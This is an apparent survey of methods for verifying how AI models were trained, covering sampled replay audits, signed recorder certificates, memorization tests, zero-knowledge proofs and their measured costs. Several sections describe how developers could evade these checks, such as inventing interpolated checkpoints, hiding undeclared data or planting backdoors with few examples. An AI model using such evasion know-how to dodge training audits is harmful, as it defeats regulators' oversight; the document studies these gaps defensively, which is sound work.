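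In one test, a language model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned for 200 steps, with the learning rate quadrupled at five of them. Three of the five altered steps were among the 30 top-ranked steps. An auditor who samples 19 steps takes 16 from those 30, so the chance of missing all three is 14/30 × 13/29 × 12/28, or about 9 percent. The other three draws lower the chance of missing every altered step to 8 percent. An auditor who sampled uniformly from all 200 steps would need 74 draws to get that chance below 10 percent.

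The ranking worked poorly when the provider skipped updates instead. In two of three runs, none of the five skipped updates ranked in the top 30, and the auditor would have needed 92 draws, more than with even sampling.

Xia and colleagues then timed complete audits of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned for 100 steps. They set each sample size to give a 90 percent chance of selecting a tampered step.

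| Tampering | Draws, even sampling | Draws, guided sampling | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

An auditor could not choose these sample sizes in practice, because Xia and colleagues calculated them using their knowledge of which steps they had tampered with. All the timings come from auditing a single honest run.

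Guided sampling has a milder form of the weakness behind the blindfold attack. The provider knows the scoring rule before training starts and can try to make a false step look ordinary. With 10 draws from 200 steps, uniform sampling catches a single false step 5 percent of the time. Guided sampling takes eight of those draws from the 30 most unusual steps and two from the 192 steps not yet drawn. If the false step is outside the top 30, the chance of catching it drops to 1 percent. With four draws or fewer, rounding means all the draws come from the top 30, so the chance is zero.

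The number of draws also understates the auditor's work. To check one step, the auditor has to replay training from the last checkpoint before it, and sometimes also the interval before that checkpoint to confirm the change in loss. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and one skipped update in a run of 100 steps, then drew ten steps to check. The auditor accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the provider had reported an update of size zero and the replay gave 0.085. Checking these eight steps took 34 replayed steps and about 145 seconds, while the training had taken 363 seconds.

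In separate tests covering 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the replays matched exactly. An exact match requires the auditor to use the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. The provider also has to use deterministic operations, which slow training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the total slowdown was 13 to 50 percent, depending on the length of the training texts, and nearly all of it came from these operations.

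The auditor has to see the model, the checkpoints and the sampled data. The prototype also drew its random numbers locally instead of from the public beacon, so an outsider would have to trust the auditor that the draw came after the record was complete.

### Checking during the run

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the random checks into the training run itself. They want readers of machine-learning papers to be able to confirm what data went into a model without training it again. A recording program runs on the trainer's machine and does the following at every update:

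1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch.
2. The training program performs the update, and the recorder logs the fingerprint and hash of the result.
3. The recorder derives a random number from these entries and a secret. The number calls for a replay in 1 percent of cases.
4. If it does, the recorder restores the earlier state, repeats the declared update and compares the results.

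The trainer has to commit to each result before it learns whether the recorder will replay it. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, so the trainer cannot swap the weights in between. The recorder signs every entry and produces a certificate, which a verifier can later check on one core of an ordinary processor. The recorder repeats each sampled update on the trainer's own chips with the same compiled program, so differences between types of hardware don't arise.

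To make a fingerprint, the recorder multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashes the product. Liu and Sharma prove that if the random matrix has 20 columns, a cheater who changes a row of weights must alter at least 21 of them to leave the product the same. To help catch changes the fingerprint misses, each replay also compares one randomly chosen weight.

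Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia describe an earlier design in *Probabilistic audits for verifiable training and outcome improvement in decentralized learning* (2026) that also replays a random sample but doesn't use fingerprints. According to Liu and Sharma, the checkpointing and replay it requires place a heavy burden on both trainer and verifier. On a model with 100 million parameters, the version with fingerprints ran much faster than what they call a naive baseline of the older kind, which copies out the full training state for possible challenges. A more careful implementation of the older design might narrow the gap.

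Even with fingerprints, the recorder needs a copy of the optimizer state to repeat an update. It can save time by copying less often and starting each replay further back. If it copies the state every M updates, a replay begins on average (M − 1)/2 updates early, so the cost per update is

c / M + p × r × (M − 1) / 2,

where c is the cost of a copy, r the cost of replaying one update, and p the share of updates selected for replay. If a copy takes as long as an update and p is 1 percent, the cheapest interval is about 14 updates.

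The recorder increased the training time of a 2.02-billion-parameter model by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The model was split between two H100 chips, and much of the copying took place while the chips were exchanging data anyway. The largest models are trained on thousands of chips, far more than this test used.

The system almost always detected when training texts were added, removed or replaced at rates that other researchers have found sufficient to corrupt a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easiest for random checks to catch. If a trainer makes k false updates and the recorder replays 1 percent of all updates, the chance of catching at least one false update is at most 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 95 percent for 300 false updates and 1 percent for a single one. Liu and Sharma argue that a cheater would need about 100 complete training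 runs to get one past the checks, but 99 runs in 100 would pass if each contained only one false update.

Their proven guarantee is even weaker against changes designed to preserve the fingerprint, because a replay then exposes the change only if the one randomly chosen weight was altered. That is very unlikely when only a few thousand of 2 billion weights change. However, when Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour on chosen texts without changing its fingerprint, the fingerprint detected every attempt they report.

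The larger risk is the recorder, which signs the certificate on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma describe a version in which a cryptographic proof shows that the recorder ran correctly, but their practical version relies on obfuscation because it is faster. They scramble the recorder's code and assume that the trainer can neither copy it nor alter it without invalidating the certificate. Parts of the recorder also run in the same Python process as the trainer's own code, where Liu and Sharma call the protection "best-effort". A trainer who extracted the signing key could certify a run that never took place. That risk may be acceptable for Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard of research models, but a company or government with more at stake would put far more effort into breaking the program.

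### Fines in place of certain detection

Some designers of blockchain schemes accept that a cheater may escape detection and try to make cheating unprofitable. *SEDULity* describes an earlier scheme in which verifiers replay randomly chosen stages of training. The earlier scheme's designers proved that a prover loses profit if it doesn't train every stage honestly, a property they call incentive security. *SEDULity* makes a similar claim for its own participants, provided that the system's parameters are well chosen.

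A small sample can be enough to make cheating unprofitable. As a simplified example, suppose a training job costs the provider $1 million, and the client pays $1.1 million, or nothing if an audit finds a false segment. A provider who skips a tenth of the work saves $100,000. If the client replays two random segments, it catches the provider 19 percent of the time, which reduces the provider's expected payment by about $209,000. A provider who skips only 1 percent saves $10,000 but reduces its expected payment by about $22,000.

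A provider that skips any share f of the segments saves that share of its costs, but n random replays catch it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which is at least f. If the fee covers the cost of the job, the provider therefore expects to lose at least as much in fees as it saves, and each extra replay increases the expected loss. This assumes that replays detect every false segment, never flag a genuine one, and take place before the client pays.

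Verifiers can cheat too. If almost every record is genuine, a paid verifier can save money by approving them all without replaying anything. The earlier blockchain scheme has a "capture-the-flag" protocol to deal with this, and *SEDULity* also includes such a protocol to make checking worthwhile.

This reasoning works for a provider who cheats to save computing, because the gain from each false segment is tiny. But a developer who hides a period of forbidden training gains something whose value doesn't depend on how many segments are false. Suppose the forbidden training is worth $100 million to the developer, which keeps the model even if the verifier discovers the gap. If the chance of discovery is 3 percent, the fine must exceed $3.3 billion to make the violation unprofitable on average. To bring that figure down to $200 million, the verifier would have to replay half the run.

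Repeated audits improve the odds of catching a cheating developer. A developer who hides one false segment in each of 20 runs, with a 3 percent chance of discovery each time, has a 46 percent chance of being caught at least once. But a developer who needs only one forbidden model may face that 3 percent risk only once.

Xia and colleagues note that deterrence also depends on enforceable penalties, but they did not test any. A client can withhold a fee and a blockchain can confiscate a deposit, but neither option exists between rival states unless both have put up something of value beforehand. Discovery might also harm a government in non-financial ways, for example if its rivals then abandoned the agreement. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from the forbidden model might still accept a 3 percent risk of discovery.

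## Testing whether the declared data were the data used

Choi and colleagues developed a test that needs little enough computation for a verifier to run it on every segment, not only a sample. It relies on a form of overfitting. Just after training on a piece of text, a language model predicts that text better than similar text it hasn't seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. Each checkpoint therefore carries traces of the data used shortly before it, which the verifier can compare with the data listed in the transcript.

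The results date from 2023 and come from small language models, the largest with 1 billion parameters.

### Measuring memorization

Choi and colleagues define a memorization score for a training example d and a set of weights W:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d.

The held-out data are examples from the same dataset that the developer leaves out of training. The seed derived from the committed dataset determines which examples are held out, so the developer can't choose them. If the average held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, the score for d is 0.2.

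A positive score may only mean that the text is easy to predict, so the verifier also looks at how the score changes from one checkpoint to the next:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

Easy text is easy at both checkpoints, so most of that effect cancels out.

The verifier can plot the scores on a grid, with a row for each segment's data and a column for each checkpoint. In an honest run, the average score in a row stays near zero until the model trains on that data, jumps at the next checkpoint and then slowly declines. The highest value in each row therefore lies on the diagonal, where the data and the checkpoint belong to the same segment.

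Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a random ordering of the data instead of the true one. They also found it in three Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had published along with their checkpoints and exact data order. They could see the pattern with a sample of 1 percent of the data, and sometimes with 0.1 percent.

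The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last 18 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the scores of recent and held-out text largely overlapped, but they still differed clearly in the 1-billion-parameter model. The weakness near the end matters because data used late in training tends to affect the finished model most.

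To test whether a checkpoint fits its declared data, the verifier finds the median Δ for examples from the whole dataset, then counts how many sampled examples from the segment exceed it. If the segment's data had no special connection with the checkpoint, about half would, and the probability of at least 65 out of 100 doing so by chance would be about 0.2 percent. The test can't check the order of examples within a segment. It also needs at least two checkpoints per epoch, because otherwise every example would belong to the same segment.

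### Data left out

A developer might claim to have used safety-related training data that it actually skipped, or a hired provider might bill for training it didn't do. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, and Choi and colleagues use this to estimate how many there are:

1. The verifier computes Δ for a sample of held-out examples and finds the value that separates the lowest 10 percent from the rest.
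2. It computes Δ for a sample of the segment's declared examples and finds what share lies below that value.
3. It divides this share by 10 percent.

To see why this works, let s be the share of the segment that the developer skipped, p the share of held-out examples below the cutoff, and h the share of genuinely trained examples below it. If the developer skipped examples at random, the share b of all declared examples below the cutoff is

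b = (1 − s) · h + s · p.

The first term can't be negative, so b is at least s · p, and s is at most b / p.

Suppose p is 10 percent, h is 0.5 percent and the developer skipped 20 percent of the segment. Then b = 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%, and the estimate is 2.4 / 10, or 24 percent. If the developer had skipped nothing, the estimate would be 0.5 / 10, or 5 percent. If the model hardly memorized its recent data, h would be almost as large as p, and the estimate would be close to 100 percent whether or not the developer had cheated.

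Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data missing and sampled 1 percent of the data to make the estimate. The estimate clearly separated honest segments from all three kinds of false ones. For honest Pythia models, it was close to zero with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but they report that it gave no useful limit with 70 million. Longer gaps between checkpoints also weaken the estimate. With gaps of 5,000 steps, it rose to about 5 percent for the honest 1-billion-parameter model. A verifier who didn't know what to expect from an honest run couldn't tell whether that meant a little skipped data or none.

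The estimate isn't a strict upper limit either. In some of the GPT-2 tests it came out slightly below the true share, because fewer than p of the skipped examples fell below the cutoff. A developer could make this more likely by skipping documents that have near-copies elsewhere in the segment. The model will learn most of their content anyway, so their Δ may look normal. Skipping these documents changes the model less than skipping others, but it would save just as much computing. A high estimate doesn't prove cheating, so the verifier has to replay the segment to confirm it.

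### The cost of checking every segment

For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on the sampled examples at the checkpoints before and after it. It also computes the loss on equally large samples of held-out data and of the whole training set at the later checkpoint. That makes four loss computations per sampled example, each taking about a third of the computing of a training step on the same text. With a 1 percent sample, the cost is

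4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of the training compute.

Replaying just one of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments takes 5.6 percent of the compute used for training, about four times as much as running the memorization tests on all 18. The full protocol therefore uses those tests to help choose which segments to replay. The verifier also looks for sudden changes in the held-out loss and for updates that are much longer or shorter than their neighbours. It adds some segments at random, because if a developer cheats in every segment, none will stand out.

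A verifier may not have the hardware to replay even one segment of a very large run. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the developer could rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save more closely spaced checkpoints. The verifier would run the same tests on those checkpoints and repeat the process until it reached a segment short enough to replay.

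### Glued and invented checkpoints

Choi and colleagues simulated gluing by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weight update at the join was far larger than the others. The checkpoints after it also lacked the fading traces of data from before the join that an honest run would show. A verifier could detect both signs without rerunning any training.

A forger can avoid the long update by inventing checkpoints on a straight line between the two runs. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint, then interpolated between it and the final weights. They spaced the invented checkpoints so that the held-out loss followed the honest curve exactly, but none of these checkpoints had the peak expected for its declared data. They got the same result with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The test therefore has an advantage over replaying only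 the largest updates, which leaves a forger free to invent the rest.

A developer who interrupts a declared run to train on forbidden data is harder to catch. If the developer then trains on the next declared segment before saving a checkpoint, the model will have memorized that segment as expected. The model may also retain some memorization of earlier segments, because the checkpoints before and after the forbidden training come from the same run. A long period of forbidden training might make that memorization unusually weak, but the gluing experiment joined two separate runs, so it doesn't show whether a verifier would notice.

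### Data added in secret

The memorization test can't find undeclared data because the verifier has to know an example to compute its score. A model trained on all the declared data and some other data will still have memorized the declared data.

Choi and colleagues tested this by adding data to the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run. They added either about 250 million tokens of web text (50 percent more data) or about 25 million tokens of GitHub code (5 percent more). The memorization test showed no difference in any of these cases. The added data did make the segment's update noticeably longer, and a replay with only the declared data ended further from the recorded weights than honest replays did.

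Choi and colleagues tested the smallest Pythia model by adding 1/32 more data to one training segment, using text of the same kind. Replaying the segment revealed even this addition. They also report a visible spike in the length of the update when the affected segment was in the middle of training.

So a verifier can detect fairly small additions if it replays the right segment. A developer can avoid an unusual spike by adding data to every segment, but any random replay is then likely to expose the additions. If the developer removes an equal amount of declared data to keep the updates at their normal length, the test for skipped data may detect the removal. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would pass all the tests that don't involve replay. For the same reason, the protocol can't yet detect small amounts of copyrighted text or the few examples needed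 to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

Undetected added data is the more serious gap for a regulator enforcing a compute limit, because a developer who adds data has used more compute than it reported. One who skips declared data has used less, which doesn't break the limit. The test with 1.3 percent overhead detects skipped data, so the verifier has to rely on update lengths and replays to detect added data.

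Liu and Sharma compared their recorder with Choi and colleagues' memorization test and found that the test could not reliably detect added text. They argue that a model can show all the expected memorization of its declared data and still have trained on something else. The comparison confirms this weakness, which Choi and colleagues had already acknowledged.

### Traces of training order in finished models

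Later work found that a finished model also carries traces of the order of its training data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these traces to help developers prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. Their test needs no intermediate checkpoints. It computes the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of the original training examples, then checks whether examples from later in training tend to have higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model can show such a correlation only by chance, so the probability of a false accusation is known exactly.

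The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. With a million examples, chance alone typically gives a correlation of about 0.001, so a true correlation of 0.01 is ten times the noise. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo, another family of open language models. In all but six cases, the probability that chance would produce a correlation this strong was at most about 1 in 100 million.

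The traces also survived repeated passes over the data. Choi and colleagues saw their effect in a GPT-2 run with two epochs. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the data order of the first epoch in one OLMo model after it had trained on another 544 billion tokens, and in a second model after another 2.3 trillion. They also trained small models on simple stories for up to ten epochs, reshuffling the data each time. In the finished models, they could detect the order of many, but not all, of the earlier epochs.

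According to its published documentation, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. The test strongly suggests that it was trained on the version with duplicates, and the probability that the match arose by chance is about 10⁻⁶⁰. Such an error can occur without cheating, but the result shows that a verifier can sometimes correct a developer's account of its data using only the finished model and the candidate datasets.

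The method has the same limitation as the memorization test when used to check compliance. A correlation with the declared order is evidence that the model trained on the declared data, but the correlation could remain even if the developer had skipped part of that data or added a great deal more.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for signs of when a model had seen its training data in its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes a text. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. A simple classifier could tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, even for names the classifier hadn't been trained on. Accuracy fell to about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, when the task was to tell at which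 of two stages the model had seen a particular training question. Further training on a mixture of the data removed that weaker signal completely.

A verifier of training data needs information about particular examples, and the signal was weakest for those. It was also easy to change. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on an old set, that set looked like the most recent one. Their method might still help a verifier who suspects that a model trained on particular undeclared material, because average activations differed between names the model had seen and names it had not. They did not test the method for that purpose, and their data were artificial.

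### What an informed cheater could try

A forger who knows about the memorization test could fine-tune each invented checkpoint on the data declared for its segment, which would create the missing peak. Choi and colleagues suggest in a footnote that this would make the updates suspiciously long, but they did not test it. Because the forger doesn't know which examples the verifier will sample, it would have to fine-tune on most of the declared data. That would take about as much computing as honest training, so a thief would have little reason to do it, but a developer hiding how it really trained its model might accept that.

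A developer who adds undeclared data could use them early in a segment and train on the declared data last, just before saving the checkpoint. The developer could also secretly lower the learning rate to keep the update at its normal length. Choi and colleagues list a lower learning rate as a possible attack and leave open whether it would spoil the training. Replaying the segment should expose either trick, but the verifier would have no particular reason to choose that segment.

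Erasing the traces of training order may be harder. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' tests, the three fine-tuned models with the weakest evidence had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with their loss on the original kind of training data rising from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. Nobody had fine-tuned these models to remove the traces, though, so a careful cheater might do less damage.

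Neither Choi and colleagues nor Liu and Sharma report an attack optimized against the memorization test. The interpolation experiment comes closest, but there the forger only matched the held-out loss. The test's detection results therefore come from cheaters who made little effort to evade it.

In reinforcement learning, which developers now use widely for language models, the model produces outputs and learns from the scores they receive. Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol because the training data don't exist before the run, so the developer can't commit to them or derive a seed from them. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested some models that had gone through preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, but they looked for traces of the earlier training on ordinary text. Their results don't show whether a verifier could confirm the data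 used in the later stage. To check a stretch of reinforcement learning by replay, the verifier would have to reproduce the model's outputs and their scores as well as the updates.

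## Cryptographic proofs in place of re-running

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a verifier confirm that a developer computed its training steps correctly, without repeating them or seeing the weights and data. The verifier holds only commitments to the starting weights, the dataset and the final weights. The proof shows that the developer knows weights and data matching these commitments, and that applying the declared training rule to the starting weights and data gives exactly the final weights. "Zero-knowledge" means the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of these two claims.

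Anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less. Producing it takes far more computing than the training itself.

### From a training step to a proof

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes parts that most of these schemes share. The prover first commits to the weights and the data. The prover will later have to reveal selected values without revealing the rest, which a polynomial commitment allows and a plain hash of a file does not. A polynomial commitment treats the numbers in a matrix as values of a polynomial. The prover can later give the polynomial's value at any one point, with evidence that the value matches the commitment.

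The prover then rewrites the training step as arithmetic in a finite field. The field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and results wrap around when they reach p. Fractions become whole numbers by scaling. Take the earlier step, in which a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2.0 and a learning rate of 0.01 gave a new weight of 0.48. With a scale of 10,000, these become 5,000, 20,000, 100 and 4,800, and the rule becomes

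10,000 × (old weight − new weight) + r = learning rate × gradient.

Both sides equal 2,000,000 here, and the remainder r, which accounts for rounding, is 0. The prover must also show that r lies between 0 and 9,999. Otherwise, the prover could enter any new weight and choose r to balance the equation. The prover shows that r is in range with a lookup argument, which proves that a number appears in a public table. Lookup arguments also handle functions that are hard to express with addition and multiplication, such as exponentials, by using a table of inputs and correct outputs.

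Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they sum to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 2x. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 4 and 6, and the verifier checks that they add up to 10.
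2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 14 there, so the prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 14.
3. The prover sends f(5, y) = 8 − 2y. The verifier checks that 8 + 6 = 14, then picks a random value for y, say 7, which gives −6.
4. The prover opens the commitment at f(5, 7), which is also −6.

A prover who claimed a sum of 11 would have to start by sending a false formula, such as 4 + 3x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula matches the true one only if the verifier picks x = 0. After any other choice, the prover has to defend a false claim in the next round. In some systems the verifier picks x from a field of about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, so a cheater has practically no chance. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In practice, provers usually replace the verifier's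 random choices with hashes of the messages so far, so the verifier doesn't have to be present. They also mask the messages, which could otherwise leak information about the weights.

The result is a proof that one set of committed weights follows from another. To cover a whole run, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, use incrementally verifiable computation. Each proof after the first covers its own training step and the claim that a valid proof exists for the previous step, so the last proof covers the entire run. The prover doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, combine the proofs for different layers and steps without following the order of training. They also designed a proof for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and for its effect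 on the gradients.

### What a complete proof settles

Since the arithmetic is exact, the verifier needs no tolerance threshold, and invented checkpoints fail just as they would under bit-exact replay. A complete proof also leaves no unchecked segments where a forger could hide a false join. The verifier doesn't see the weights or data, though in many schemes it must know the model's architecture.

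Developers train in floating-point numbers, but most proofs use scaled whole numbers. Because the proofs are exact, a developer can't train the usual way and then prove a whole-number version of the same run. The two would round differently and drift apart, so the developer would have to use the proof's arithmetic from the beginning.

As with replay, the verifier also needs separate evidence of where the starting weights came from, because a thief could fine-tune a stolen model and prove every step. A valid proof shows that the developer trained on the committed dataset, but that dataset may contain forbidden material or have been put together to mislead. The developer may also have done other training runs that the proof doesn't cover.

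### Measured costs

According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early proofs of training covered simple models such as decision trees and logistic regression, which has one weight for each input. For example, Garg and colleagues worked on proofs for logistic regression in 2023. The table lists reported proving times for larger models.

| System | Model | Proving time |
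|---|---|---|
| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues | 10 million weights | under 1 second per update |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, an image network | about 15 minutes per iteration |
| VeriLoRA | language models of 3 to 13 billion weights, LoRA only | 122 to 249 seconds per step |

These times come from different machines and security settings, and the number of weights is a poor measure of the computation involved. An image network like VGG-11 applies many of its weights at many positions in each picture, so one training step takes many operations per weight. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 78,000 iterations, the length of the ResNet-20 runs described earlier, would take 2.2 years on the same hardware.

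VeriLoRA covers the largest models but only LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA doesn't change the original weights, so the prover can commit to them once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds, and reuse the commitment at every step. Proving a step still takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. A fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps on the 13-billion-parameter model would take about four minutes to run and almost three days to prove.

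In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim much shorter times for LoRA, of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. They also claim to fold all the steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. These figures are hard to interpret because Xia and colleagues list the size of Akgül and Borg's model as not reported.

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving takes so much time and memory. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers takes many smaller operations, and most provers can't use the parts of a GPU that make AI training fast. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the weights at 2 bytes each. This fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover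 handles one layer at a time. Committing to the intermediate values and moving them in and out of memory also take time.

Two older systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, save work by proving only randomly chosen iterations. The verifier still doesn't have to see the model, but parts of the run again go unchecked. Liu and Sharma think cryptographic proofs of training are usually too slow to be practical, so their recorder relies on fingerprints and occasional replays.

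### Proving where training ended

Another way to save work is to prove something about the finished weights and ignore how the developer reached them. For some simple models, an optimum-vicinity proof shows that the weights lie close to the best possible ones for the committed data. It works when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than some minimum rate μ in every direction. Such a loss has a single minimum, W*, and at any weights W

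distance from W to W* ≤ length of the gradient at W / μ.

For example, with one weight and a loss of (w − 3)², μ is 2. At w = 3.1 the gradient is 0.2, so the minimum is at most 0.2/2 = 0.1 away. The prover has to prove only one gradient computation over the whole dataset, however many steps training took. The check also stops a developer from trying many random seeds until one gives a model with a convenient bias, because every acceptable model lies near the same point.

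Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights meets the condition, but deep networks don't. Their loss has many minima and flat regions, so a small gradient doesn't show that the weights are near a good model, let alone a particular one. Even for simple models, the proof contains no information about who did the training or how much computing it took.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove how well a finished language model performs. The auditor decides what to measure, such as the loss on ordinary text, and what range of results is acceptable. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then runs the model on those texts and proves that the committed weights give the reported result. An auditor could use this to check a claimed capability, or to test whether the loss on a particular document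 is suspiciously low, a sign that the model may have memorized it.

Because the proof leaves out gradients and optimizer steps, the computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of training. For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the larger model's speed, an audit with a million tokens would take about three days. These times are sums for the operations that Liang and colleagues benchmarked, not measurements of a complete proof. Despite its name, which stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, the method doesn't show that any declared training took place, so a thief could commit to a stolen model and pass.

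### When a certified model misbehaves

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes in which a company proves that its finished model is accurate or fair without revealing the model. Most of these schemes certify the model's behaviour on one fixed audit dataset, and users then assume that it will behave the same way on other data of the same kind. A company can make this assumption false by engineering its training data. In one demonstration, a model was certifiably more than 99 percent accurate on the audit dataset but less than 30 percent accurate on fresh samples from the same distribution.

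The cryptography worked as intended, since the model did achieve 99 percent on the audit data. Luck and colleagues propose stricter security definitions for such audits and a protocol template that they prove meets them. Liang and colleagues choose the test data after the company has committed to the model, which also makes it harder for the company to prepare for the audit. This helps less if the auditor takes its texts from a public benchmark that the company can guess.

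The published attack targets audits of a model's behaviour and doesn't forge a proof of training, but a proof of training wouldn't stop it. The company could commit to the engineered data, train on it exactly as declared and prove every step. A regulator who demanded a proof of training and a proof of accuracy would then receive two valid proofs for a model that fails in use. To prevent this, the regulator needs some control over the data or an audit the company can't prepare for.

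### A proposal for frontier-scale training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put forward a design for the largest training runs. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would add about 500,000 times the computing of the training itself. For a run that costs $100 million, that would be $50 trillion. Their own design is meant to add 2 to 10 percent to the developer's costs, mainly because it proves only small samples of the run:

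1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the architecture and training procedure.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them.
3. During training, the developer's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain. Devices on the links between servers hash the network traffic.
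4. Once the chain is final, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
5. The developer repeats the selected computations on its own GPUs and proves that they follow from the committed inputs and match the committed results.

The network devices are there because the developer produces all the other hashes itself and could invent a consistent set for computations that never took place.

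The proofs would use the developer's ordinary floating-point numbers. The prover breaks each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and shows with whole-number equations that the GPU rounded correctly. This takes about 90 equations for every multiplication and addition. The sumcheck shortcut doesn't work because it relies on sums that come out the same in any order. The auditor therefore picks 4,605 random entries from each matrix product, and the prover proves those correct. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the check misses it more than 99 percent of the time.

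Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for the 405-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1. Proving one full training step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest ten such proofs, 10,000 checks of single operations and 600 checks of one or more layers, for a total of $326,000, or 0.33 percent of a $100 million budget. Most of the expected overhead comes from making the GPUs deterministic, which adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Hashing adds another 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

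However, the low price and the main security estimate apply to different versions of the audit. In the security analysis, the auditor checks 1,000 steps and, if 1 percent of all steps are false, has only a 0.004 percent chance of missing them all. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million, or 14 percent of the budget. With ten full proofs, the auditor would miss the same share of false steps 90 percent of the time, though the many smaller checks would improve the odds. Even the 1,000-step audit would catch a single false step only about 1 percent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this last point, and they expect that checking only a compute limit would need far fewer proofs.

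Storage raises a similar problem. The cost estimate assumes the developer keeps the weights from only the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes. But the auditor may ask about any step if it reveals its seed after the run, and keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81,000 terabytes. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps in between, or the auditor could draw a sample before each batch of weights is deleted. The paper describes both options, but its security estimate doesn't apply to repeated draws.

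Honest developers might also fail an audit. Large clusters suffer from silent data corruption, in which a chip occasionally returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. If each affects a different step, an audit of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would include between one and ten of them on average. The developer might be unable to reproduce the recorded values for those steps, and under the rules, the auditor must reject a run when the developer can't open a sampled value. The paper lists distinguishing these errors from deliberate changes as one of 13 open problems.

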